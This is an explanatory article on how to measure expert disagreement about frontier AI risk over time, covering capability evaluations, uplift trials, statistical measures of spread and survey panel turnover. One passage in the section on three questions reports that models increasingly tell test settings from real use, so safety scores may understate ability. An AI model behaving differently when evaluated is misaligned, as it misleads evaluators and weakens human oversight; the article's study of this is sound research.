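# Measuring expert disagreement about frontier AI risk over time

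## What does it mean for experts to disagree about an AI model's risk?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish some of the results. Scientists, forecasters, officials and the companies' own staff can read the same results and disagree about how much harm the model could do. Research on expert disagreement measures these differences over time to find out whether experts agree more or less as evidence comes in. Its methods come from opinion surveys, forecasting and the risk assessment of nuclear plants and other hazardous technology.

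Expert opinion carries unusual weight in assessing AI risk because the worst outcomes have never happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI misuse against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Estimates therefore rest on judgement, which people can state as a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Published credences about AI span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

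Both figures concern AI in general. A question about one named model over the next twelve months is much narrower, so the same person can assign 20% to the general claim and 0.01% to the narrow one without contradiction. Most existing data are about the general question.

### Models, tests and thresholds

This section concerns frontier models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as particularly capable general-purpose AI. A general-purpose system can write, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI did a single job, such as ranking search results. An evaluation is any systematic assessment of what such a model can do or what effects it might have.

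The simplest evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks such as several hundred questions on virology. Benchmarks are cheap to run, repeatable, and make it easy to compare models. But they test the model alone, without a person using it to try to achieve something. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a model can score below its real ability, and that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

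In a red-team exercise, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, such as prompts that get it to give instructions for making a weapon. The exercise usually stops once the model produces the harmful text, so testers don't learn whether a reader could use that text or whether a search engine would have been just as useful.

A human uplift trial measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the groups' performance. The group without it normally keeps basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of the aided group and H is the performance of the unaided group. If 15% of the aided group and 5% of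 the unaided group finish a laboratory protocol, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability.

These trials can take months, and members of the control group may use a commercial chatbot after hours, which makes the comparison less clear. Because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, the trials use harmless stand-in tasks, and somebody still has to judge how far skill at those tasks carries over to building a weapon.

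Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes a threshold from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold does not quantify "significantly", so two competent people can disagree about whether a given set of results meets it.

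### Three questions in one

"How dangerous is this model?" combines three questions, and experts can disagree about each one separately. The capability question is what the model can do, or enable a person to do. The harm question is how likely and how severe harm is, given that capability. The action question is what the developer or a government should do about it.

Jackson and colleagues emphasize the gap between capability and harm, calling capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Whether a model's ability leads to casualties also depends on attackers' motives and resources and on targets' defences, and a benchmark score contains almost no information about either. Experts can disagree even about a model's capabilities after reading the same test report. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use,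 so a reassuring score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a virologist and an intelligence analyst read one such test report and agree that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% per serious attempt. The virologist expects two serious attempts in the coming year. The analyst, who has spent a career watching the groups that might try, puts the chance of a single attempt at 2%. The model then adds about 8 percentage points to the virologist's probability of an attack within the year and 0.08 points to the analyst's. Their estimates of the added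 risk differ roughly a hundredfold, although they agree about the test.

A health official might agree with the analyst about capability, harm and the figure of 0.08 points, but disagree about whether to release the model. The analyst would release it with filters on biology questions, because it would also speed up vaccine research. The official would hold it back, because one extra chance in 1,250 of a biological attack is more than she would accept for any product.

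Experts can also disagree about a risk and still agree on what to do about it. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can produce very different figures for expected annual damage and still rank the available countermeasures in the same order. The virologist might endorse the filters the analyst proposes. So a joint decision is weak evidence that the experts assign similar probabilities to the risk. A joint finding that tests "could not rule out" serious help is even weaker evidence, because someone who thinks such help is 5% likely and someone who thinks it is 60% likely can both sign it.

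### Disagreement and uncertainty

Experts disagree when their credences or estimates on the same question differ at the same time. Uncertainty is how unsure a single expert is, as shown by the width of that expert's own estimate. The everyday phrase "uncertainty among experts" does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose the ten people on each of two panels estimate the probability that a certain model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within five years. In the unanimous panel, everyone says 10%. In the split panel, five people say 0.1% and five say 19.9%. Both panels have an average of 10% and also a median of 10%, if the median is taken, as usual, as the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. The headline "Experts put the risk at 10%" would fit either panel, although nobody in the split panel gave that estimate.

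The members of the unanimous panel do not disagree, but they may be very uncertain. Each might add that anything from 1% to 40% would be defensible. Members of the split panel may each be quite confident in their estimates, with half at 0.1% and half at about 20%. A good test could narrow everyone's range in the unanimous panel while disagreement stayed at zero, or it could create disagreement if the members interpreted the result differently. In the split panel, the same test might bring the two groups' estimates closer together. A fall in disagreement between two dates is called convergence, and a rise is called divergence. Several formulas measure the gap between people's estimates, and they sometimes give different answers about whether it has grown.

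### Words and values

Some differences between experts' answers disappear once the experts agree on definitions, such as what counts as a "catastrophe". California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. METR, in a document on developers' safety frameworks, suggests a definition that starts at thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people and did little other damage would be catastrophic under the bill's definition but not under METR's. Two experts with identical expectations would therefore report different probabilities of "catastrophe" if they used different definitions.

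People use "uplift" even less consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses among leading organisations. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next.

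The baseline for measuring risk also varies. In the policies that METR collected, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a baseline without generative AI. Bengio and colleagues instead define marginal risk as what a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. A new model that only matches last year's best can therefore offer large uplift over the tools of 2021 but add almost no marginal risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a laboratory trial, treats uplift as too poorly defined to measure easily and recommends recording success at several points along a protocol instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict.

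An easy way to check whether experts disagree only about wording is to specify the event, the size of the harm, the baseline and the date, then ask everyone again. If their estimates then agree, they had been interpreting the original question differently.

Differences in values remain after that check. Risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person or organisation is willing to take, can differ between people who share every credence, like the analyst and the health official above. Field tried to separate preferences from beliefs by asking AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and asking separately about factual claims, such as whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. The separation is imperfect because someone who expects no harm has less reason to wait, and preferences in Field's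 sample were correlated with beliefs.

The wording of a question can also mix the two without anyone noticing. Field's respondents rated the statement "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance could both strongly agree, so broad agreement hardly limits how far apart respondents' credences could be.

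### Whom to ask, and how

Nobody keeps a register of experts on AI risk, and the people researchers consult know different things. Machine-learning researchers understand how the systems work and are easy to find in conference author lists, but many have never thought about what a biological attack requires. Domain specialists, such as virologists and network-security engineers, know well what attacks in their own fields require. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that meaningful estimates need both kinds of knowledge, and that few people have both.

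Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments. They are practised at giving numerical estimates on unfamiliar questions, though Jackson and colleagues leave open whether this skill extends to something as technical as one step in a cyberattack. Developers' staff work with a model before the public does and may see results that are never published, but the company that pays them also wants to sell the model. Outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, don't have that financial interest, but what they can find out depends on the access they get.

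The choice of whom to survey can create or hide a disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. A year of relevant professional experience or one accepted paper was enough to qualify. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them were recruited through a single fellowship programme. They agreed much less than the academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 against 3.27, where 5 is strong agreement). If Field had recruited from three such fellowships, the spread of answers would probably have been different even though nobody had changed their mind. Field acknowledges that people who already care about the subject may also be more likely to reply.

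Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts, and it takes several forms. A survey collects answers from a sample of people at one time. A repeated panel collects answers from the same people at intervals, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in who is answering. In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probability that specific events will happen by a set date, and are later scored on their accuracy. In a Delphi process, experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often over several rounds. In a staff poll, a developer's employees judge one particular model. Such a poll addresses a named model's risk more directly than most surveys do, but it includes only people inside the company.

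## Which number best expresses how far apart experts are?

Suppose five experts in a survey estimate the probability that a new model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within five years at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The developer then publishes further test results, and the same experts, in the same order, revise their estimates to 1%, 4%, 15%, 40% and 60%. All five are more worried, but it isn't obvious whether they have moved closer together. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has grown from 49.9 to 59 percentage points, while the ratio between them has fallen from 500 to 60.

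No formula for disagreement is best for every purpose, and the common ones give conflicting verdicts on these ten answers:

| Measure | First round | Second round | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, points | 18.8 | 22.6 | Further apart |
| Interquartile range, points | 19 | 36 | Further apart |
| Mean pairwise difference, points | 23.8 | 30.8 | Further apart |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 2.4 | 1.8 | Closer |
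| Interquartile range, log-odds | 3.2 | 2.8 | Closer |
| Mean pairwise difference, log-odds | 3.4 | 2.6 | Closer |
| Pairs on opposite sides of a 10% threshold | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No change |
| Share of total variance due to disagreement | 27% | 28% | Almost no change |

### Spread in percentage points

The standard deviation expresses how far answers typically lie from their average. To calculate it, take each answer's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. The first five answers average 15.2% and have a standard deviation of 18.8 points. The later five average 24% and have a standard deviation of 22.6 points, so by this measure the experts diverged. (Statisticians who treat the five as a sample from a larger population divide by four instead of five. That gives 21.0 and 25.3 points, and the same verdict.)

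Squaring gives extreme answers a lot of weight. In the first round, the expert at 50% accounts for more than two thirds of the sum of squares, so one person with an unusual view can produce most of a panel's standard deviation.

The interquartile range is less sensitive to such people. It is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ranking and the answer three quarters of the way up. With five experts these are the second and fourth answers, so the range grew from 19 points (1% to 20%) to 36 points (4% to 40%). The range would have been the same if the top expert had said 95%. The drawback is that it wouldn't change even if everyone in the top quarter of a large panel became convinced that a catastrophe is coming.

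*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends that whenever researchers publish a headline forecast, they also show the range covering the middle half of experts' answers. It uses data from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers about AI in general. After combining two versions of the question, it estimates that the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all human tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048. The middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60%.

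The mean pairwise difference is the easiest measure to explain to people who don't use statistics. It is the average gap between two experts across all possible pairs. Five experts make ten pairs, and their average gap rose from 23.8 to 30.8 points.

### Spread in log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has −4.6, and 0.1% has −6.9. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 9% to 50%. If each expert's answer is first converted to log-odds, the experts converged by all three measures of spread, with the standard deviation falling from 2.4 to 1.8.

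Both verdicts are correct because different experts moved furthest on each scale. From lowest to highest, the experts' answers rose by 0.9, 3, 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. The larger rises were towards the top, so the answers spread out in percentage points. In the same order, the odds grew by factors of roughly 10, 4.1, 3.4, 2.7 and 1.5, so the lower answers partly caught up on the odds scale.

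Percentage points are the right scale for comparing expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, an expert who moves from 20% to 40% expects 2,000 more deaths on average, while one who moves from 0.1% to 1% expects 90 more. An official deciding how much to spend on safeguards has good reason to care more about the first change.

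Log-odds are the better scale for studying how people respond to evidence. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. In log-odds, the result adds the same amount to the estimate of everyone who gives it the same likelihood ratio. Suppose experts at 1% and 20% both think a result is three times more probable if the model is dangerous. They should move to about 3% and 43%. The gap between them grows from 19 to 40 percentage points, even though they agree about what the result means. In log-odds, the gap stays at 3.2.

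Log-odds also show large relative differences between small risks. Someone at 1% expects ten times as many deaths as someone at 0.1%, but the difference of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial next to the gap between 20% and 50%. Adamczewski uses averages to illustrate the problem. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so making one person's estimate ten times lower barely changes the result. Averaging on the log-odds scale and converting back gives about 3.2% and 1.0%.

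That sensitivity is useful only if experts mean their extreme answers literally. An expert who writes 0.1% may have worked through the steps of an attack, or may just mean "very unlikely". The gap between 99% and 99.9% is also as large in log-odds as the gap between 1% and 0.1%, although few decisions would depend on the difference between 99% and 99.9%. Researchers who want to report convergence should choose the scale before they see the second round of answers and publish the results on the other scale as well, because the choice of scale can determine whether experts appear to have converged.

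### Answers of exactly 0%

If even one expert in a hundred answers 0% or 100%, the standard deviation and mean pairwise difference of the log-odds cannot be calculated, because the log-odds of those answers are infinite.

Answers of 0% or 100% are common. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within ten years, and the median answer was 0%. Adamczewski could not average the survey's forecasts in log-odds because, for nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to people's answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

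The usual fix is winsorising, which means replacing extreme values with a chosen limit, but the choice of limit can determine the result. If the lowest of the five experts had answered 0% in the first round instead of 0.1%, an analyst who replaced the zero with 0.1% would get the same standard deviation as before, 2.4. Replacing it with 0.01% would give 3.2, and with one in a million, 4.9. If the analyst instead raised every answer below 1% to 1%, the standard deviation would be 1.8, the same as in the second round, and the convergence would disappear. Adamczewski tried several limits on the survey data and found that the choice was subjective and had a massive effect, so no headline result relies on winsorising.

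The interquartile range in log-odds can still be calculated when a few experts answer 0%, because all that matters about those answers is that they rank lowest. In the five-expert example, it falls from 3.2 to 2.8 whether the lowest expert first said 0.1% or 0%. But it fails if more than a quarter of the panel answers 0% or 100%. For automation by 2103, the middle half of Adamczewski's distribution runs from 25% to 100%, which is an infinite range in log-odds.

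The problem is easier to prevent when collecting the answers. If a form accepts only whole percentages, someone whose estimate is 0.3% has to type 0%. Researchers can avoid this by accepting answers such as "1 in 300", and can ask anyone who still answers zero whether they mean less than one in a thousand or less than one in a million.

### Thresholds, groups and camps

Sometimes the size of a gap matters less than whether the experts are on opposite sides of a decision threshold. Suppose a regulator would hold the model back if the chance of an attack were above 10%. Two of the five experts put the chance above 10% in the first round, and three did in the second. The majority now supports holding the model back, but the panel is still split three to two, so six of the ten possible pairs still disagree about whether to do so.

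Whether the panel converges or diverges depends heavily on the threshold. At 3%, the panel goes from a three–two split to a four–one split, which is convergence. At 30%, it goes from four–one to three–two, which is divergence. The share above a threshold is therefore informative when a law or a company policy sets the threshold, but arbitrary when a researcher picks it afterwards. It also discards a lot of information, since with a 10% threshold, experts at 9% and 11% count as disagreeing while experts at 11% and 99% count as agreeing.

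Cliff's delta measures how consistently one group gives higher answers than another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare experts with the public in a monthly forecasting survey about AI. The calculation pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, counts the pairs in which the first group's member gave the higher answer, subtracts the number in which that member gave the lower answer, and divides by the total number of pairs. A delta of 1 means everyone in the first group gave a higher answer than everyone in the second, and 0 means neither group tends to answer higher.

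In the five-expert example, suppose the AI researchers answered 1%, 20% and 50%, and the security analysts answered 0.1% and 5%. The researcher's answer is higher in five of the six researcher-analyst pairs and lower in one, so delta is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It is still 0.67 in the second round because the order of the answers hasn't changed. Delta uses only that order, so it is the same in percentage points and in log-odds, and answers of 0% don't cause problems. It therefore doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. If every analyst said 1%, delta would be 1 whether every researcher said 2% or 90%.

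Murphy and colleagues report a delta of 0.26 between experts and the public for the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles will provide in 2030. The experts' forecasts tended to be higher but overlapped a great deal with the public's. For the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, delta was −0.04, too small to distinguish from chance.

None of these measures reliably distinguishes a panel with two camps from a panel with one broad range of opinion. The split panel described earlier, in which five people say 0.1% and five say 19.9%, has an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 9.9 points. So does a panel with a near-consensus and one dissenter, in which nine people say 6.7% and one says 39.7%.

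Statisticians have formal tests for whether answers have more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test measures how far the answers are from the closest single-peaked distribution. Another method fits one bell curve to the answers, then two, and checks whether the second curve improves the fit by more than chance would. Neither is useful with five people. With larger panels, rounding to 1%, 10% or 50% can create false peaks, and changing from percentage points to log-odds can create or remove real ones. Researchers should therefore plot the answers as well as run the test.

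In Adamczewski's plots, for example, the estimated probabilities that machines will be able to do every occupation form two large clusters for the years 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The estimates did not split this way for any year when the survey asked about every task instead of every occupation, although the two questions sound almost equivalent.

Even those clusters may not mean that experts fall into separate camps. Suppose ten people expect full automation at dates spread evenly from 2050 to 2140, and each is confident to within a few years. If asked how likely full automation is by 2095, five would say almost 100% and five would say almost 0%. Their answers would form two clusters even though their expected dates are evenly spread.

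### Splitting variance into uncertainty and disagreement

The measures so far describe only the differences between experts. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, can also include how unsure each expert is, and the total is exactly the sum of these two parts.

For a yes/no event, imagine picking one of the experts at random and using that person's probability p to decide whether the event happens. The overall chance of the event is mean p, the average of the experts' probabilities. An event with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The total variance is therefore mean p × (1 − mean p), and it has two components:

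- Uncertainty within people is the average of p(1 − p), which equals mean p − mean p².
- Disagreement between people is the variance of p, which equals mean p² − (mean p)².

Here mean p² is the average of the squared probabilities. When the two components are added, it cancels and leaves mean p − (mean p)², which is the total. So:

mean p × (1 − mean p) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

For the first five answers, written as fractions, the total is 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129. Of this, 0.094 is uncertainty and 0.035 (about 27%) is disagreement. In the second round the total is 0.182, of which 0.051 (28%) is disagreement. Disagreement in points has grown, but uncertainty has grown almost in proportion, because more of the experts now give probabilities far from both 0% and 100%.

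This share has a built-in limit that makes it hard to interpret for rare hazards. If no expert gives a probability above 20%, disagreement always accounts for less than 20% of the variance, however the answers are distributed. In the split panel, half the experts think an attack is about 200 times as likely as the other half do, yet disagreement accounts for only 11% of the variance. A low share on a question about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that experts agree.

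The same rule applies to a quantity, such as next year's inflation or the number of attacks in a year. The total variance is the average variance within each person's forecast, plus the variance between the means of those forecasts. To use this rule, researchers need to know how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues therefore asked forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on many questions. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below.

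They then fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers. They used a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on only one side, such as dollars invested. They combined the curves into a pooled distribution, then split its variance. Drawing from the pooled distribution is equivalent to picking a panellist at random, with some adjustment for who had responded, and drawing an outcome from that person's curve.

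Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The questions were about AI in general, including investment, electricity use and benchmark scores, not the danger of any model.

On the question about work, for example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The median 25th and 75th percentile forecasts were 9% and 28%, so experts' own ranges were about as wide as the middle half of the panel's central forecasts. The variance was therefore split almost evenly, with 53% due to experts' own uncertainty and 47% due to disagreement between them.

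Experts' forecasts differed more for later years. For 2025, the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and disagreement made up 35% of its variance. For 2030, the figures were 22 points and 47%. That share rose by only a third, but the standard deviation between experts rose from about 3 points to about 15. Reporting only the percentage share can therefore hide most of a change in disagreement.

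The method also relies on an assumption about extreme outcomes, because half of each person's probability lies outside the 25th to 75th percentile range and is filled in with a beta or gamma formula. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in those tails, which strongly affect the variance. For hazards, where the worst outcomes matter most, a survey would do better to ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles too. The pooled distribution describes the panel's views but isn't necessarily its best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work finding that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a poorly calibrated one.

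### Disagreement about scenarios and disagreement about effects

Two people may forecast different economic growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of disagreement. The researchers surveyed economists, AI experts (employees of AI companies and policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Each person also gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for several outcomes, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario. From these answers, the researchers calculated the implied forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

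This gives a four-way split of the variance. For AI experts' forecasts of US economic growth in 2050, the shares were:

| | Uncertainty within people | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will occur | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Outcomes within a scenario | 65.1% | 31.1% |

AI experts therefore disagreed about growth almost entirely because they expected different growth within the same scenario. This kind of disagreement accounted for 62% of the variance in forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, more than all the uncertainty within individuals' own forecasts. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagreed mainly about its future capabilities.

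The experts disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement barely affects the variance because the split counts it only to the extent that it changes expected growth. The economists' average growth forecasts for 2030 were only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. An economist who gave the rapid scenario 20% would therefore expect only about 0.13 percentage points more growth than one who gave it 6.7%, if they agreed about everything else.

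The result can reverse when the difference between scenarios is larger. The study's appendix has an example with two invented forecasters. The first expects growth of 8% with rapid progress and 2% without it, and gives the rapid scenario a 40% probability. The second expects 6% and 2.4%, and gives the rapid scenario a 10% probability. Disagreement about which scenario will occur makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios makes up 3%.

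Another weakness of the 2050 figures is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people can therefore agree about the scenario and still expect very different AI in 2045, and the split counts that difference as disagreement about effects. The forecasts for 2030 largely avoid this problem. They show the same pattern in a less extreme form, with AI experts' shares of 14% for disagreement within scenarios and 0.5% for disagreement about which scenario would occur.

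Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who assign the same probability to "rapid" progress may be imagining different AI capabilities, because each scenario combines progress in office work, science and robotics. They think this had little effect because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. Some sets of answers also implied a negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios, which is impossible. The researchers removed these, including one in eight of the AI experts' forecasts for growth in 2050.

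All these outcomes are economic, not hazards. Growth has a long historical record, which the survey displayed prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have relied on it too much. Mass-casualty attacks using AI have no such record. Rapid progress might also multiply the chance of a serious cyberattack even if it added only a percentage point to growth. Disagreement about capabilities would then matter far more for forecasts of attacks than for forecasts of growth. A survey could test this with the same four-way split by asking for the probability of an attack under each of several possible test results.

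### Why spread is a poor measure of uncertainty

Researchers who have only one number from each expert may use the spread of those numbers to estimate how uncertain the experts are. Economists have studied this shortcut for decades because surveys of inflation and growth usually collect point forecasts (single best guesses).

In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) compared disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. They used a US survey in which the same forecasters gave both a best guess and probabilities for different ranges of inflation and output growth. They measured consensus by how closely the best guesses agreed, and uncertainty by how widely each forecaster's probabilities were spread. The standard deviation of the best guesses tended to understate the uncertainty in the forecasters' own probabilities.

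*Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) splits a forecaster's error into two parts. One is particular to that forecaster, such as a misreading of the latest data, and the other comes from events that affect everyone's forecast, such as a war that raises oil prices. The spread between forecasts leaves out the second part. Ten forecasters may all predict 2% inflation while knowing that a war could double it. Lahiri and Sheng show that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from these shared shocks, so disagreement is a reasonable stand-in for total uncertainty when conditions are stable and the forecast covers a short period.

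Neither condition holds for a new AI model's risk over five years. Someone may find a way around the model's safeguards, or a group with the skill and motive to misuse it may appear, and either event would make every expert's estimate wrong in the same direction. So even if a panel's answers move closer together after a test, its members may be as unsure as before.

The remedy is to measure each person's uncertainty separately. Binder, McElroy and Sheng do this in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which asks for full probability distributions. They calculate each forecaster's uncertainty from the variance of that person's distribution, for horizons of one to five years. A survey about an AI model could do the same by asking each expert for low, middle and high estimates of a quantity, such as the number of serious attacks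 the model will contribute to.

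## How can a real change of opinion be told from a change in the panel or the question?

Five of ten experts estimate the risk from a new model at 1%, and the other five at 20%. A year later the organisers repeat the survey, but three of the experts who said 1% have changed jobs and don't reply. The other seven give the same answers as before. The median has risen from 10.5% to 20%, and the standard deviation has fallen from 9.5 to 8.6 percentage points. The organisers could announce in a press release that experts have become more worried and now disagree less, although nobody has changed their mind.

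Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the standard deviation falls on that scale too, from 1.60 to 1.45. If the three people had instead missed the first survey and joined the second, the same answers would have looked like divergence.

### Panels that change between surveys

Researchers can repeat a survey with a new sample each time or with the same people, known as a matched panel. Many panels mix the two, because some members leave, others join and others skip a round.

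Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters. In February 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, announced that 50 forecasters expected growth at an annual rate of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Only 42 of the 50 had answered the previous survey, and six others who answered it had dropped out, so part of the drop may have come from pessimists replacing optimists.

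Turnover in a panel matters most when the differences between its members persist, as they did among inflation forecasters surveyed between 1992 and 2006. Those who expected high inflation in one survey tended to expect it in the others, and those who were unusually unsure tended to stay that way. About 34 people answered in a typical quarter. About 25 of them answered again a year later, along with ten or so people who had not answered the first survey.

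If people joined and left the panel at random, turnover would only add noise, which a larger sample would reduce. Engelberg and colleagues found no good evidence that turnover was random. Without such evidence, researchers can only calculate limits on what the full panel would have answered. In the ten-person example, the three missing people could now hold any view. The standard deviation for all ten could be as low as 7.2 points, if the three had moved to the average of the other seven, or as high as 39.8, if they had become certain of disaster. The original 9.5 lies inside that range, so researchers can't tell from the second survey whether disagreement rose or fell.

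Engelberg and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's central estimate against that person's own uncertainty, with an arrow from one survey to the next. Researchers who want a single trend line should restrict it to a fixed group, but that can be hard over long periods. In 2004 the survey's staff considered a panel of people who had taken part continuously since 1999 and found that nobody qualified. Matching people between two dates at a time is more practical.

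The make-up of fresh samples can also change. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the survey invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. In 2023, women took part at about two thirds of the base rate, and people who had studied for a first degree in Asia took part at 84% of it. This second group tended to expect advanced AI sooner and to give higher estimates of the risk.

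AI Impacts makes a good case that missing responses barely affect the survey's median estimate of extinction risk. Even if the least worried 5% had quit early, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question on extinction, the median would still have been 5%. The same argument doesn't work for the standard deviation, which is much more sensitive to extreme answers.

### Asking the same people again

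For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 machine-learning researchers who had answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people. The team knew of no earlier study that had re-contacted respondents to an AI forecasting survey.

The matched question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2062 to 2076. The fresh samples' date barely changed, from 2058 in 2016 to 2060 in 2019.

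The researchers could not distinguish the 14-year delay from chance, and it appeared in only one version of the question. Twenty-seven respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Their median answer for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which makes the date earlier, from about 2063 to 2059. The other 22 gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead and became more sceptical, with their median probability for the next 40 years falling from 22% to 10%. In separate tests, the change was significant among the 22 (p = 0.03) but not among the 27 (p = 0.86), where p is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance.

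A matched panel gives little information about those missing from it, in this case 303 people. The 49 in the panel were probably not typical of the original sample. Their combined date in 2016 was already four years later than the full sample's, and only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply.

The study was not designed to measure disagreement within the panel, but its published averages show how easily such a measurement could mislead. Among the 27, the mean number of years until a 90% chance fell from 11,315 to 625, while the median rose from 97 to 100. The standard deviation in years must therefore have fallen by more than two thirds, which could be mistaken for a broad move toward agreement. The drop came from a few enormous answers that had shrunk, while the typical researcher's forecast had hardly moved.

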